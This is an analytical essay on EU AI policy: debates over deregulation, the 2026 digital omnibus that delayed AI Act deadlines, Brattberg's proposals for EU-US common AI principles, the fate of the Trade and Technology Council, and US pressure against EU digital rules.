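Csernatoni argues that deregulation is "no panacea" for Europe's lag in AI. She blames a fragmented market, a shortage of investors willing to take risks, and dependence on American cloud companies far more than she blames EU law. She cites Draghi's figures that only 11 percent of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030, and that 73 percent of the foundation models released since 2017 came from the United States. By her account, Draghi put more of the blame on regulation. Anu Bradford reached a similar conclusion to Csernatoni's in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024).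 Bradford also blames harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's weaker record of attracting foreign talent.

Unlike the GDPR studies, neither of them isolates the effect of regulation statistically. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because privacy law can do measurable harm and still explain less of Europe's position than shortages of capital and computing power. Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors before they start. This weakens her case, because if she is right, part of the capital shortage is itself an effect of regulation. Her claim that the United States and China lead because of aggressive state-backed investment fits China better than the United States, where private investors supplied that $68 billion.

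She thinks deregulation would also reduce the EU's influence. Other governments listen to the EU on AI partly because it holds its own market to high standards, and if it drops them under pressure, she expects American companies and rival powers to set the agenda. She wants the EU to keep its rules and spend much more on its own cloud services, chips and AI companies. She cites a Bertelsmann Stiftung report that put the cost of full digital independence at €300 billion over a decade. She now wants the EU to foster "European AI champions", but in their 2020 paper she, Brattberg and Rugova were more sceptical, observing that decades of French and German support for national champions had usually achieved little.

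### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, six months after Csernatoni published her paper, the Commission went further in the direction she had criticised by proposing the digital omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, the proposal was to amend the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's laws on online privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing. Only the AI part is now law.

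The AI part dealt with the lack of technical standards for the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The Commission proposed to begin the countdown to the rules' application only once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain and voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026).

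On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal with fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
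| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay matters more than the dates suggest because the European Union also confirmed a grace period for products already on the market. A vendor that starts selling hiring software before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the software's design. The delay gives vendors sixteen more months to qualify for the grace period.

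Other changes make compliance easier. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system that was previously open only to the very smallest. This addresses the cost at the centre of the 2021 dispute. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it. Machinery moves out of the Act's main regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The omnibus also strengthens some supervision, for example by giving the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

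The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) defends the new timetable as a way to have standards in place before the rules apply. This is a good reason for some delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant. But the delay does not guarantee that the standards will arrive. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they may have to guess again in 2027 if the standards are still unfinished.

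Critics object to the omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU postponed most of the requirements without reducing them. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, and they may prepare later for the next deadline.

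The economic gains look small beside the problems Csernatoni describes. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029, while the gap between American and EU venture investment in AI was $60 billion in 2023 alone. The true benefit could be larger, because savings on paperwork don't include the value of products that companies never launched because of the rules, but nobody has shown that it would come close to closing the gap.

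The data part of the package bears more directly on the concern about training data in the 2020 paper. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to make it easier to train AI on personal data but would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) criticises the position for weakening privacy in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, counts more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the privacy provisions.

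Turki (2026) writes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission proposed these changes without a full impact assessment. She also cites a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded that the changes would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR to demand the data the company held on them and to defend their rights at work. As the EU loosens such rights to help developers, it can offer less of the trust that was supposed to attract buyers to European AI.

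## Why he wanted the EU to set rules with the United States

Brattberg and his co-authors wanted the EU to agree on principles for AI with the United States, rather than rely on its market alone to spread its rules. They advised against a European "third way" between America and China, and against overemphasizing digital sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to make its own choices about technology and depend less on foreign suppliers.

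Brattberg and his co-authors had mostly practical reasons. They thought that, at most, the United States or China could go it alone in AI. Europe had few large digital companies, so it would lose by cutting itself off from global supply chains, and its developers needed data from the rest of the world to train good systems. But they still supported some sovereignty, and wanted Europe to shield sensitive technology from Chinese buyers and to count AI as part of its "strategic autonomy" in defence.

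### Common or complementary principles

As an alternative, they proposed that the EU, the United States and other democracies adopt "a common or at least complementary set of AI principles". Complementary principles are easier to achieve, because the EU could require by law what the United States only recommended. A transatlantic working group of officials, companies and civil society groups would develop standards and ethical guidelines. Japan might join, since its principles for human-centric AI resembled the EU's on safety, privacy and transparency.

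They also wanted the EU to work through existing bodies, including the G7's new Global Partnership on AI, the International Organization for Standardization, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that had adopted AI principles. They would not have excluded China from talks on AI ethics.

Setting rules with the United States was more plausible in July 2020 than it may look now. The Trump administration supported the OECD principles and the Global Partnership, though it also warned Europe not to overregulate. Brattberg and his co-authors expected a Democratic administration to be keener to work with the EU on digital issues, so they knew their advice depended partly on who governed in Washington.

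The Brussels effect spreads EU rules abroad without anyone else's agreement, and the EU alone decides what those rules contain. To negotiate shared rules, the EU must give up some of that control. In return, the other government applies the rules at home, including to companies that sell nothing in Europe.

The EU can, up to a point, both cooperate with the United States and seek a first-mover advantage. If European and American experts agreed on how to test whether software that ranks job applicants treats men and women equally, the EU could require vendors to run the test while an American agency only recommended it. Vendors would need only one test for both markets, which would make it cheaper to sell one version everywhere and so strengthen the Brussels effect. It is much harder to combine the two approaches on whether vendors must test at all, because a first-mover advantage comes from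 legislating early and cooperation is easiest before either side has legislated. Once 27 governments and the European Parliament have settled that question in a law, EU officials have little left to offer Washington.

### What the Trade and Technology Council achieved on AI

At the EU's suggestion, the EU and the United States went on to launch the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in June 2021, which was larger than a working group on AI. Ministers met about twice a year, with ten working groups of officials beneath them. The EU hoped to improve trade and set joint technology standards, while the Biden administration mainly wanted to bring Europe closer to its policy on China.

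In *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Brattberg (2024) called the impact of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council mixed but counted AI among its successes. He credited it with three measures, none of them binding on companies: a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, common definitions of AI terms, and a voluntary code of conduct that he said laid the foundation for the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI.

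The roadmap was a plan for officials to develop shared ways of evaluating AI. In the joint statement from the TTC's April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium (White House, 2024), the two sides called it essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between their regulatory systems. The phrase "as appropriate" left each side free to diverge when it saw fit. The two sides had also published and then updated a list of AI terms with agreed definitions. The list is useful because regulators who mean different things by "bias" cannot compare test results, but it does not require anyone to run tests.

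Brattberg's claim about the code of conduct is the hardest to support. G7 leaders called for the Hiroshima process at their summit on 19–21 May 2023, and EU and US officials announced their plan for a joint code at the end of that month. The EU-US work may well have shaped the code the G7 published in October, but it did not start the Hiroshima process. The EU and the US named only the G7's code in the Leuven statement, and merely encouraged developers to apply it.

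At Leuven, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute also committed to a regular dialogue, in which they would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and future trends. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the institute was a government body that studied the risks of advanced AI.

Brattberg argued that the TTC made progress on new issues because neither side had clear rules on them yet. The TTC's AI work fits this argument, since most of it took place while the AI Act was still a draft. The argument also suggests that such work would have become harder once the Act was law, whoever was US president.

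### His criticisms and proposals

Brattberg complained mainly that the TTC rarely settled disputes or produced clear policies. When American subsidies for green industry angered Europeans in 2022, the two presidents set up a separate task force. Talks on steel and critical minerals ended without a deal. The EU also refused American requests to use the TTC to discuss the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its competition law for the largest platforms. He thought that airing complaints in the TTC had still helped bring the two sides closer on digital rules, but any benefit did not last.

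He also found that companies and civil society groups had too few chances to contribute and were losing interest, even though companies have much of the expertise on AI and chips. His consultancy's clients could gain from more access, but in 2020 he and his co-authors had already wanted companies in their working group.

Brattberg proposed that the two sides review the Trade and Technology Council together, cut the number of working groups and hold ministerial meetings once a year. Meeting every six months pushed officials to produce quick results on problems that could not be solved quickly. A small secretariat would handle outside suggestions, and members of Congress and the European Parliament would have their own forum. Countries such as Britain and Japan could join agreements after the EU and the United States had reached them.

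His most radical idea was to split the TTC into a Transatlantic Tech Council and a Transatlantic Trade Council, since its technology work had gone better than its trade work. A tariff dispute would then be less likely to hold up talks on AI. But separate councils help only if both sides keep trade and technology apart. The US commerce secretary linked them in November 2025, when he told the EU to relax its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to Velliet (2026) in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French think tank Ifri.

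### What became of the TTC

Brattberg saw a "serious risk" that a second Trump administration would treat the TTC as a relic of the Biden years, abandon it and deal with individual member states instead. He thought some technical cooperation could continue without political direction, especially on digital issues, because the United States would face the same problems.

He was largely right about the TTC. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, an Atlantic Council brief, Calcara (2026) judges that the TTC is unlikely to return in its previous form and is unsure whether Washington wants a replacement. In December 2025 the United States announced Pax Silica, an initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Sweden and Greece joined but the EU did not, and Calcara cannot tell how far Washington deliberately excluded it. Japan, which Brattberg and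 his co-authors had hoped to bring into talks with the EU, signed its own technology deal with the United States, as did Britain and South Korea.

His hopes for technical cooperation have fared worse. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This gave the AI Office's partner in the dialogue agreed at Leuven a mandate to resist the kind of rules the AI Office enforces. Officials and standards bodies may still be in contact, but Calcara describes the formal forums on AI as a feature of the Biden years and suggests that the two sides could create a small, informal group on AI export controls.

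Brattberg had assumed that even a Trump administration would want common approaches to digital problems. Instead, the administration scrapped much of the AI policy it inherited and tried to stop American states from writing their own AI laws, which left the EU with few federal rules to align with.

### The American campaign against EU digital rules

The administration also attacked EU law directly. Velliet lists the AI Act and the GDPR among its targets, but the DSA has drawn the most anger because American officials regard it as censorship. More than 60 percent of the posts on X in which they criticised European digital rules mentioned censorship or free speech. Velliet rejects the charge, pointing out that the DSA applies only to services offered in the EU and leaves the definition of illegal content to EU and national law.

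In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. The State Department told its European embassies to lobby against the DSA. In December it barred five people from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had attended the TTC meeting in Leuven in April 2024. The other four were from groups that campaign against disinformation and online hate.

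The EU made some concessions. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, it promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", though it kept the DSA and DMA out of the negotiations. That spring, it had delayed fines on Apple and Meta as trade talks approached, but it later fined them €700 million in total. In December it fined X €120 million. Velliet finds it hard to tell how much of the digital omnibus was due to American pressure and how much to Europe's own priorities, since large European companies had also called for a pause to the AI Act.

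The dispute grew worse in the summer of 2026. In June, the EU adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff commitments in the joint statement (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). A month later, members of Congress urged Trump to investigate the DSA and DMA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On 23 July, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Trump responded the next day by announcing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliatory tariffs (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade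 practices*, 2026).

The two sides still talk about trade. According to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU ministers online on 30 November. Most of these disputes concern platforms, not AI. But the Commission has had the power to fine American AI developers since August 2026, and a government that answers a fine on Google with tariffs could respond to those fines in the same way.

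### Whether the EU should go its own way

Velliet thinks American hostility is a reason for the EU to hold firm, because any concession would damage its credibility and create more instability. She wants Europe to speed up its work on digital sovereignty, including plans to keep essential services running if a foreign government disrupts access to the cloud. Britain's experience supports her view. Britain delayed an AI bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and its technology deal with the United States commits it to "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". If this is what shared principles now mean, the EU could agree to them only by weakening its own rules.

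But Europe depends on the United States, the country it would be defying. American companies dominate Europe's cloud market, and Calcara puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at just 4 percent. Even the "AI gigafactories" the Commission is supporting in the name of sovereignty will probably rely on American-designed chips. He expects influence over AI to depend more on control of "choke points" in the supply chain than on regulation alone. Europe has one in ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in machines for printing chips. But national governments control exports and disagree about China, so the EU cannot easily use ASML as leverage.

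This dependence makes it riskier for the EU to enforce its rules, and friendlier relations did not remove that risk. Calcara thinks EU-US relations on AI probably reached their lowest point under Biden, who had supported the TTC. In January 2025, Biden's administration restricted exports of AI chips and put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states under stricter licensing than some other EU members, which European leaders feared would undermine the single market. Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025.

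Velliet suggests that the EU still work with the administration on cybersecurity, fraud and the protection of children online, and talk to members of Congress and state legislators about AI and data. The states are promising partners because many want to regulate. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in March 2026 fifty Republican state lawmakers protested White House pressure to drop their bills. Calcara would start by cooperating on older types of chip, where European and American manufacturers both fear a flood of Chinese supply. Such projects could rebuild some trust, but they would not give the two sides the common principles for AI that Brattberg and his co-authors wanted.
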